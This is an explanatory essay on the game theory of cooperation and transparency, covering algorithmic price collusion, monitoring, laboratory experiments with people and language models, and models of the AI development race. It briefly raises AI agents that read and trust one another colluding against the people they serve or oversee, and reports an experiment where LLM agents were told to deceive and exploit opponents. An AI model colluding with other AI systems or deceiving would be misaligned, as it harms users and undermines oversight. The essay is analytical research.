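A payoff table lists only the players' gains, so it leaves out effects on anyone else. If two shops cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers pay more. A program such as DUPOC can support that cartel as effectively as it can support an arms treaty.

In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (2015), Bruno Salcedo modelled firms that set prices with algorithms their rivals can eventually decode. A firm can't change its algorithm immediately, so a rival that has decoded it knows how the firm will respond to each price. The firm can therefore choose an algorithm that keeps its price high only while the rival does the same. A rival that decodes this algorithm then profits by raising its own price.

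Salcedo shows that, for a range of parameters, the firms earn close to monopoly profits in every equilibrium. This is stronger than the folk theorem, which leaves fierce competition as a possible outcome. Salcedo's result holds only if firms are committed to their algorithms for long enough. If a firm could secretly replace its algorithm as soon as its rival had decoded it, the rival would have little reason to rely on what it had learned.

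Publishing actions can have the same effect without algorithms. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing individual concrete producers' prices, hoping to encourage competition. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found in 1997 that prices had risen by 15–20% within a year, and concluded that publication had probably helped the firms coordinate.

Secrecy between the firms doesn't necessarily protect customers either. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies competing firms that rely on the same outside algorithm, which observes demand or costs and discloses whatever will maximise their joint profits. The most profitable policy conceals some of this information. Prices then respond less to market conditions and are sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge. A regulator should therefore consider who receives the information.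 It can collect detailed prices to look for collusion without showing them to the firms.

AI agents that can read and trust one another may collude against the people they work for or those meant to oversee them.

### When monitoring finds that the other side is cheating

A monitor can work as intended and still detect defection too late to preserve cooperation. In the running example, at δ = 0.9, a monitor that needs seven rounds to prove a defection doesn't deter cheating, however accurate it is. The proof still helps the victim, who does best to defect as well once it arrives and gets 1 instead of 0 from then on.

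Evidence about a rival's capabilities or incentives can have the same result. Suppose Row's T is only 2, so it wants to cooperate with a reliable partner. Row thinks there is a 60% chance that Column is in the same position and will cooperate. Cooperation is then worth 1.8 to Row on average and defection 1.6, so Row cooperates. If verification shows that Column's T is 5, and the players won't meet again, Row will defect.

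In both examples the victim is better off knowing. But discovering cheating can leave both sides worse off if the victim can respond only by ending an agreement that still has some value. Suppose Column secretly defects in every fifth round of a long relationship. Row averages 2.4 per round and Column 3.4, and each would get only 1 without the agreement. If Row discovers the cheating and its only possible response is to end cooperation, it must either do so and lose 1.4 per round, or continue and let Column know that cheating goes unpunished. A milder punishment, such as a round in which Column cooperates while Row defects, could save the agreement if Column is willing to accept it.

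The United States faced a similar choice over North Korea. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea had frozen its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. In October 2002 American officials told North Korea that they knew it had a secret programme to enrich uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and restarted its plutonium reactor. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

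## What do experiments with people and AI agents show?

Economists have run many laboratory experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most give the players perfect information and vary the payoffs or the chance of another round, so they test the folk theorem rather than transparency. Only a few vary what the players can see.

### Does meeting the threshold produce cooperation?

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. In most of the experiments, two people played the prisoner's dilemma for money until a computer ended the game at random. They knew the chance of another round, which serves as δ, and could see each other's past moves. Each person played the whole game at least seven times, usually with a new partner.

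People responded much more to the chance of another round once they had experience with the game. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had people play against a pre-programmed opponent, with only one game at each setting. Cooperation in the opening round rose only from 19% to 36% as the chance of another round rose from about 10% to 90%. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate from the later experiments that, with the same payoffs, the same increase in the chance of another round would raise opening-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in a person's first game, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth.

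The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round, depending on whether δ was high enough for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium.

| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |

The threshold therefore works well as a necessary condition. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had already found that cooperation falls to low levels as players gain experience if no equilibrium supports it. But only about half of people cooperate even when an equilibrium supports it. In the experiments with a δ of at least 0.75, all of which met the threshold, first-round cooperation in the seventh game ranged from 0% to 87%.

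The experiment at 0% had a δ of 0.75. Its payoffs were equivalent to those of the running example, except that the sucker's payoff, S, was −15 instead of 0. S doesn't affect the threshold for grim trigger, because in equilibrium each player is sure that the other will cooperate. A real player who isn't sure has to consider how much they would lose by cooperating if the other defects.

One way to allow for this doubt is to suppose that the other player is equally likely to use grim trigger or to defect in every round. If grim trigger is still the better choice, cooperation is "risk dominant". This requires

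δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S),

which is 0.6 in the running example, compared with the equilibrium threshold of 0.5. With S at −15, it rises to 0.9.

Risk dominance doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In the fifteenth game, people cooperated in the opening round 63% of the time when cooperation was risk dominant and 20% when it wasn't. Cooperation rates were high only when a player needed very little confidence that the other would cooperate. With the running payoffs, a player should choose grim trigger over constant defection if the other player is at least 50% likely to use it too at δ = 0.6, 20% at δ = 0.75 or about 6% at δ = 0.9.

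People's confidence also depended on their experience. They were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round if their previous partner had done so, and 6 points more likely after a 15-round game than after a five-round game.

Most people's choices fitted one of three strategies: constant defection, grim trigger, or tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. So people who cooperated generally punished defection, as the theory requires.

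### Experiments that varied what players could see

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) compared perfect, public and private monitoring in otherwise identical games. The researchers divided 206 people into three groups, who played with average payoffs of T = 50.2, R = 42.2, P = 19.8 and S = 11.8 and a 90% chance of another round. Under perfect monitoring, players saw their partners' exact moves. Under public and private monitoring, they received signals of those moves that were wrong 10% of the time. Both partners could see the public signals, but only the recipient could see a private one. The researchers added the same randomness to the perfect-monitoring group's payoffs, so that uncertainty about earnings wouldn't explain any difference between the groups.

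| What players saw | Cooperation in the opening round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact moves | 65% | 46% |
| Noisy signals visible to both | 73% | 58% |
| Noisy signals visible only to the recipient | 61% | 46% |

These figures are for the last four games of each session. Over all rounds, people with shared noisy signals cooperated significantly more than people who saw exact moves. People with private signals did not differ significantly in cooperation from those who saw exact moves. This is surprising because, in theory, independent private errors make many simple agreements collapse, as in Wolitzky's two-round example.

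People adapted their strategies to the noise. If everyone with shared signals had used grim trigger, false alarms would have left them with only 37% of the possible gain from cooperation. Most of the cooperative players instead waited for more than one bad signal before punishing. Those with private signals were also slow to punish, but they were less forgiving afterwards than those with shared signals. In the published version, Aoyagi and colleagues (2019) conclude that such changes reduce the losses from noisy monitoring.

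These payoffs made cooperation easy to sustain, because the grim trigger threshold was about 0.26, far below the δ of 0.9. That left plenty of room for error, so the result doesn't show that people would tolerate the same noise when the temptation to defect is larger. Since every group received fairly accurate information, the experiment also can't show how much the groups would have cooperated without it.

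Two smaller experiments in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey suggest that very poor private information does reduce cooperation. Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama gave players private signals that were right either 90% or 60% of the time, where 50% would be chance. Players cooperated in the first round 78% of the time with the better signal and 44% with the worse one. The lower rate is about what Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect if the players met only once.

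In the other experiment, Robert Feinberg and Christopher Snyder had a computer occasionally replace players' payoffs with the sucker's payoff. Players cooperated in 68% of their choices if they learned afterwards which payoffs it had changed, but in only 21% if they didn't. However, only 16 people took part, and it is unclear whether cooperation was an equilibrium when players didn't learn this.

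The results for public signals are mixed. Aoyagi and Fréchette found in 2009 that cooperation fell as the public signal became noisier. But in a 2012 experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, people cooperated about as much as expected under perfect monitoring, even though a computer reversed one in eight of their choices and showed both players only the resulting moves.

An experiment by Rojas, also in 2012, resembled Green and Porter's cartel. A seller with low profits couldn't tell directly whether a rival had overproduced or demand had fallen. Average cooperation ranged from 24% to 34% across four versions of this game, and from 21% to 45% when sellers also learned the state of demand. In two of the versions, this extra information slightly reduced cooperation.

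Information about past actions may matter more when players keep changing partners. John Duffy and Jack Ochs paired people at random in each round, within groups of six or 14. In theory, cooperation could survive because a defection would spread through the group and eventually hurt the person who started it. But cooperation soon fell to the level of a one-time game, while people who kept the same partner continued to cooperate.

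Duffy and Ochs then gave some players information about each new partner. Cooperation increased significantly when players saw the average payoff their partner had earned in the previous match, but the increase was not significant when they saw only the partner's last action. Duffy and Ochs concluded that keeping the same partner matters more than having information about a new one. In an earlier experiment by Schwartz and colleagues, cooperation rose significantly when people learned about their partners' past behaviour.

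All of these experiments varied information about past actions. None let people read the strategy the other player had committed to follow, so they don't test program equilibrium.

### Plans and binding commitments

Of the experiments in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, one by Embrey and colleagues from 2013 comes closest to involving conditional commitments. Two people worked on a project and could see whether it succeeded, but not how hard the other had worked. They could agree on plans such as "do this now, then do that if the project fails", but nothing bound them to follow the plan. Many cooperated at first, but joint cooperation was much lower by the last round.

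Embrey and colleagues also used this game to test the theory of renegotiation. In one version, they added a medium level of effort. The theory predicted that players who could renegotiate would sustain medium effort at best, because the harsher punishments needed for high effort wouldn't be credible. But people rarely chose medium effort. The theory did have some success, as people who cooperated were more likely to use forgiving strategies in games where it favours short punishments.

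Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, studied binding commitments between AI agents that learn by trial and error. Each round has three steps:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. After seeing all the proposals, each agent decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
3. If all commit, the environment makes them carry out the plan. Otherwise, each chooses freely.

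In the prisoner's dilemma, this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. If both agents propose to cooperate and both commit, each gets 3. If either refuses to commit, both are free to defect and get 1, so neither gains by refusing. An agent whose partner proposes to defect can refuse to commit, so proposing cooperation carries no risk.

The agents still have to learn to make and accept useful proposals. In Zhu and colleagues' method, each agent estimates how its proposals will affect the others' willingness to commit. In several social dilemmas, these agents earned more than agents that either learned independently, used contracts to transfer rewards, or followed a mediator.

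These agents never have to read one another's code, and the environment enforces every agreement perfectly. The experiments therefore support the theory that binding conditional commitments help self-interested players cooperate, but they don't show how agents would behave if they had to check for themselves that a commitment was binding.

### A race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play the role of companies developing a technology. In each round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved it forward 1.5 steps. The table shows a company's immediate payoff.

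| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Choose Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that had moved furthest won a prize of 100, or the two shared it if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The risk was proportional to how often it had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

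These rules don't always make a prisoner's dilemma. In a nine-round race, two companies that always choose Safe get 59 each. Two that always choose Unsafe average about 7 each if the maximum risk is 90%, and 27 if it is 60%, so both would do better if they always chose Safe. If the maximum is 10%, they average 61 and would gain nothing by both switching to Safe. Even at 90%, a company that chooses Unsafe just once against a rival that always chooses Safe wins the prize and averages about 99.

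Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions held. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, who chose Unsafe more often.

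The findings about rivals and falling behind come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 later decisions. A rival's Unsafe choice was associated with roughly double the odds of a player choosing Unsafe in the next round. But in the preregistered model, which accounts for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others overall, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the stronger association may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

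The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, being further behind was instead associated with a lower estimated chance of choosing Unsafe next.

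All participants could see both companies' past actions, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so the experiment can't show whether transparency made people more cautious or more reckless. Hiding progress from some pairs would test the concern in *Racing to the Precipice* that learning a rival is close encourages risk-taking.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. The table shows how often the models chose Unsafe in the first five rounds, averaged over the three levels of risk.

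| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Players with similar averages can behave differently. Pham and colleagues grouped the players' sequences of moves and found 11 common patterns, all of which occurred among people. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's races, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of them.

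The models also responded to different information. People and Claude Sonnet 5 responded mostly to the rival's last move. GPT-5-nano responded most to the gap between the companies, and two of the Gemini models responded most to the maximum risk. So the same disclosure could affect one model strongly and hardly affect another.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as having a high tolerance for risk, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

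Pham and colleagues warn that a plausible move doesn't prove that a model understands the game. They tested this with 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always looked up the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, and an expected payoff only 17% of the time.

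The model's choices also depended on how the researchers presented the game. They replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, and told different stories about what the companies were doing. The story sometimes changed the model's behaviour when P meant Safe, but made no difference when Q meant Safe. The model also failed a comprehension test for this version, so its moves there are weak evidence about strategy.

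This test covered only one weak model, so it doesn't show that the other seven misunderstood the race. People can misjudge repeated games too. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment with robot opponents, people's cognitive ability predicted how close they came to playing optimally. But while it's unclear whether the seven models understood the race, their choices are weak evidence about its incentives. The experiment with the models also gave them all the same view of the race, so it doesn't test the effect of transparency.

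### Language models that read each other's programs

Program games would let researchers test transparency about strategies as well as actions. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether 12 language models could understand programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked the models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperates.

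The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't relying only on familiar names. The models did worse on programs that made random choices. Predicting a program's moves against one simple opponent is also easier than predicting how it would respond to any program a rival might write.

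Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the running example's payoffs. Each program could read the other's code as it played. After every ten-round game, each agent could see the other's program and revise its own. The agents did this ten times in each of ten runs.

The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the other agent, and some to use deception where it helped. Agents generally earned the most when playing against the cooperative agents. The deceptive agents exploited them to some degree, but didn't substantially outperform their opponents overall. When the researchers simulated evolution among the three types, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable.

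The agents' programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first game. The agents then switched to simpler strategies, mostly variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to past moves. They still adapted their programs between games to what the opponent had written. GPT-4o judged that only about 10% of the later programs, across this game and a second one involving coins, showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

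This fits the theory that repetition can replace transparency about strategies. A program that can respond to a defection in the next round has less need to predict it from the other program's code. The cooperation in this experiment is therefore weak evidence for program equilibrium in a single encounter.

The similarity-score experiment by Kundu and colleagues used a single encounter, but the language models saw only a score, not each other's programs. A more direct test of program equilibrium would have agents write programs for a single prisoner's dilemma. Only some pairs of programs would be able to read each other's code, with everything else the same. Letting some agents replace their programs after the inspection would show how much any extra cooperation depends on commitment.

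## Is the race between AI developers a repeated prisoner's dilemma?

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and they asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for a way to coordinate later, not for an immediate slowdown.

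Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a company or country that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits a stag hunt equally well. In both games, mutual restraint is better than a mutual race (R > P), and restraint is a mistake if the other side races (P > S). Only in the prisoner's dilemma would a company still race if it knew that its rivals had stopped (T > R).

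Company leaders' statements don't settle whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt either. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* opens with an exchange from January 2026, in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Players in either game would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but they would keep to the pause without enforcement only in the stag hunt.

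### A single decision

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, work out when each game applies. Two countries are racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses once between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. The model has four quantities:

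- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which adopts the technology later.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. It is less than 1/2.
- c is the cost to both countries if either accelerates, for example through misuse, war or loss of control over the AI.

Two countries that choose the same pace each have an even chance of coming first. If the baseline pace counts as cooperation, then R = (A + B)/2 and T = (1 − x)A + xB − c. Accelerating against a country at the baseline pace pays if T > R, which rearranges to

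(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side, G, is what a country gains from a better chance of coming first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if G is greater than c, and a coordination game with the payoffs of a stag hunt if G is less than c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, and coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, so G is 0.3 × 80 = 24.

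| | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 74 | 60 | 50 | 26 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 40 | 44 | 60 | 20 | −4 | Stag hunt |

Even when c is 40, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same, because it will lose c either way and can still improve its chance of winning. It should keep to the baseline pace only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above G/c, which is 60% here. If c were 25, only just above G, that threshold would be 96%.

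Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, waiting preserves the peace, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. A player whose rival is sure to deploy can't prevent a catastrophe by waiting, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its decision. In the earlier example from Tan's model, such a player deploys whenever the prize exceeds 20, whether the loss from a catastrophe is 100 or 1,000. With the same numbers in Tan's formula for a nuclear standoff, that increase in the loss raises the prize needed to justify a first strike from 120 to 1,020.

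### How likely must catastrophe be?

A simpler model replaces the fixed cost with a probability. If nobody builds a superintelligent AI, both sides get 0. If one side builds it, the AI escapes control with probability p and both sides lose D. Otherwise, the builder gains W and the other side loses W. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first AI affects the payoffs.

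Building against a rival that has stopped is worth (1 − p)W − pD, where p is the probability of catastrophe, W is the value of winning and D is the harm from catastrophe. This is less than 0, the value of a joint pause, when p exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The next table assumes W = 10 and D = 90. The last column shows the lowest probability of the rival pausing at which a side does better by pausing too, which is (1 − p)W/(pD).

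| Chance of catastrophe | T | R | P | S | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | None is enough |
| 11% | −1 | 0 | −9.9 | −18.8 | 90% |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | 44% |
| 50% | −40 | 0 | −45 | −50 | 11% |

Crossing the threshold therefore makes a pause possible, but just above it the two sides would need to trust each other almost completely.

The argument also assumes that both sides estimate the risk alike. Suppose one side puts it at 5% and the other at 20%. The first builds regardless of what its rival does. The second would pause if its rival shared its estimate, but it expects the first to build, so it builds too, for a payoff of −18 rather than the −26 it would get by pausing. Abraham and colleagues make the same assumption and list differing perceptions among the limits of their model.

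Leaders may also value winning more than the example assumes. If winning is as good as catastrophe is bad, the threshold rises to 50%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

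Unlike the desire to win, the fear of losing doesn't change the level of risk at which the game becomes a stag hunt, because a side that builds while its rival has stopped can't lose to that rival. But it makes restraint more dangerous if the rival races. Suppose defeat is as bad as catastrophe, with a payoff of −90 for each, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. The game is still a stag hunt, but a side must now be 80% confident that its rival will stop, up from 44%, for stopping to be the better choice.

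If defeat is mild, there may be no dilemma. Suppose the loser gets 0 and the risk is 2%. Racing together is then worth 3.1 to each side on average, compared with 0 for a joint pause, so both prefer the race. Game theorists call this ordering, T > P > R > S, Deadlock. Fernández Domingos and Han note that each round of their experimental race is a Deadlock. The race becomes a social dilemma only because the danger of losing everything builds up over the rounds.

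### When one side is ahead

In these models the two sides are equals, but in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) one state leads. Each state chooses to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If there is one, each state loses C. When there is little uncertainty about who would win, the paper's formulas give the following ranges of C.

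| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4–3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Evenly matched states play a stag hunt over a wide range of costs, but that range disappears when one state has a clear lead. The leader can be cautious because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard's only real hope is to race while the leader holds back. More trust wouldn't help, because the laggard races even when it is certain that the leader has paused.

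Sharing the benefits would make a pause easier to sustain. If the loser of a safe race got 30% of the prize, evenly matched states could sustain a pause once C exceeded 0.8 instead of 1.6.

Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023 to argue that states increasingly see the danger as large. These are better evidence of public concern than of how the leaders of the United States or China would weigh that danger against winning. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has cited the risk of losing ground as a reason not to regulate.

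### A race that can end in any round

The folk theorem shows that repetition can sustain cooperation even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, because players can punish defection in later rounds. AI developers do make decisions repeatedly, but a developer that wins the race outright faces no later rounds in which others could punish it.

Abraham and colleagues' second model allows for this. In each round both countries choose a pace. The race then continues with probability δ, which acts as the discount factor. Otherwise, one country develops AGI and the game ends with the payoffs described earlier. The countries also earn interim profits from ordinary AI in every round after which the race continues, and from here on T, R, P and S stand for those profits.

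Under grim trigger, both keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate until the race ends. Let M be the average of A and B, which is what each country expects from the end of a race between equals. Cooperating throughout is worth

M + δR/(1 − δ).

A country that cheats also expects M, but now loses c, because AGI will arrive on an accelerated path whoever wins. It gains G only if the race ends in the round in which it cheats, which has probability 1 − δ. If the race continues, it gets T for that round and P in later ones. Cheating is therefore worth

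M − c + (1 − δ)G + δT + δ²P/(1 − δ).

Cooperation holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

c + δ²(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − δ)G + δ(T − R).

The right side is the gain from cheating and the left side is the punishment. A and B affect G but don't appear on the left. A more decisive prize therefore raises the gain from cheating without making the punishment harsher, because no rival can punish a country that has already won.

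The table shows the largest G that the countries can resist if c is 10 and the interim profits are the familiar 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Chance that the race ends each round | Largest G that cooperation survives |
|---|---|
| 10% | 244 |
| 25% | 52 |
| 50% | 20 |
| Certain | 10 |

With the earlier G of 24, a single decision is a prisoner's dilemma. Repetition makes cooperation possible if the end is far enough off, but not once each round has an even chance of being the last. If both countries can foresee when that will happen, cooperation may unravel well before then, much as it does in a game with a known last round.

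Late detection has a similar effect. Leaving interim profits aside, a country that can accelerate for k rounds before its rival responds has a 1 − δᵏ chance of finishing while it still has the advantage. Cheating isn't worthwhile as long as (1 − δᵏ)G ≤ c. With G at 24, c at 10 and δ at 0.9, the countries can tolerate a delay of up to five rounds. If A were 500 instead of 100, G would be 144, and even one round would be too long. A decisive prize therefore shortens the response window, which is the time between the start of secret cheating and the point when responding no longer helps.

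The model is optimistic because it assumes that the chance of AGI arriving in a given round never rises, and that accelerating affects which developer gets there first but not when. If accelerating also makes AGI arrive sooner, a developer that cheats leaves its rival less time to respond.

But winning might not end the competition. Abraham and colleagues accept that the second country might even benefit from the first one's efforts, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If so, A and B are close together and the players can still punish each other later.

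### Dealings without a finishing line

AI companies also interact repeatedly in areas where no company wins permanently. They release new models every few months, decide whether to report accidents and negotiate testing standards. A company that hides an accident or skips an agreed test may gain some sales, but its rivals can respond at the next release. These interactions resemble an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma with a high discount factor δ, if the companies can see what the others have done.

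In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the whole competition is like this. Two firms keep earning profits until a disaster strikes, and neither can win outright. Suppose each unit of capability raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and disaster arrives at a constant rate whenever capability is ahead of safety. The outcome depends on that rate:

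- Below 0.5, both firms would rather race together than keep pace with safety research, and no equilibrium holds them to that pace.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and restraint are both equilibria.
- Above 1, restraint is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not.

At every level of risk where the firms prefer joint restraint, there is an equilibrium in which both show restraint. The prisoner's dilemma disappears because each firm sees the other speed up and can respond immediately.

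It returns if new capabilities stay hidden until deployment. With a discount rate of 3 per unit of time and a disaster rate of 0.6, restraint holds only if progress stays hidden for less than about 0.09 units of time. At a disaster rate of 0.9, the limit is about 0.61. Progress can stay hidden for longer when the technology is more dangerous because a firm that pulls ahead is less likely to survive to benefit from its lead.

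Real companies are probably in both situations at once. They have a continuing relationship that rewards good conduct, and some believe a decisive breakthrough may be near. The stronger that belief, the less they expect to lose by damaging the relationship.

### Companies and states

A government can change the payoffs for all the companies in its country. In the RAND example with c at 10, suppose the players are companies and a regulator fines any that accelerates. A fine above 14 would make restraint the better choice against a rival at the baseline pace, and a fine above 24 would make it the better choice whatever the rival did. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), company leaders and researchers are increasingly asking for outside restraint because they believe they can't safely slow the race on their own.

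No authority can fine both the United States and China, and states have weapons that companies lack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the two countries in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where cooperation brings the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. In this model, powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes the accumulating danger of misuse or loss of control.

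Repetition is harmful here, whereas it can help in Abraham and colleagues' model. A punishment deters only if it depends on what the other side has done, so if each country sabotages the other regardless, neither has a reason to hold back.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to use sabotage as a conditional threat, so that any state bidding for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable its project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that the threat isn't credible because neither side could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, or that a state would bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over seemingly harmless research. But they think a state might take that risk if it saw its rival's AI improving explosively, as the United States risked nuclear war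 over missiles in Cuba.

It's also uncertain whether both states are racing. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and attribute much of the talk of a race to American companies and officials. If they are right, the greater danger is that China comes to believe the talk and starts racing. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. A state that expects this can't count on T, the payoff for racing alone, so its real choice may be between R, the payoff when neither side races, and P, the payoff when both do.

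A state isn't a single player either. Roussel and colleagues point out that American parties compete in a four-year election cycle, so a government may choose a policy that helps it at the next election but harms the country later.

### More than two players

In a stag hunt, cooperation gets harder with each additional player, because any one of them might race. Suppose a company will pause only if it is at least 60% sure that all its rivals will too. A single rival would have to be at least 60% likely to pause, while five independent rivals would each have to be about 90% likely. If the companies also disagree about the danger, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody.

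Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value when the number of firms exceeds a critical level. With fewer firms, each can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Mergers could therefore reduce the danger in some cases, as could commitment devices or limits on resources.

A race among many developers can still stop if each can see what all the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh argue that the upper limit on development in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for more than two firms. Each firm that stops knows the others will notice, each of them knows the rest will notice if it stops too, and the last firm left prefers to stop as well. The argument holds only if firms observe each other immediately and completely, and if every firm would find the risk too high once it was the only one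 still developing.

### What transparency has to do in each game

In a prisoner's dilemma, transparency has to deter the players from accelerating. Showing a developer that its rival is at the baseline pace today only makes it safer for that developer to accelerate. Deterrence requires that the players will detect later acceleration within the response window and still have an effective response.

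In a stag hunt, verification has to assure each country that its rival will cooperate, and an imperfect check may be enough. Suppose a country will keep to the baseline pace if it is at least 60% sure that its rival will too, but it starts out only 40% sure. An inspection clears every country at the baseline pace but misses 30% of those that are accelerating. If the rival passes, the country's confidence rises to 69%, which is enough for it to keep to the baseline pace. The rival needs the same assurance, and each must know that the other has it.

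If one side prefers to race whatever the other does, and no later response can deter it, monitoring its conduct can't produce cooperation. Accurate monitoring would show that it is racing, and the other side would then have no reason to wait.

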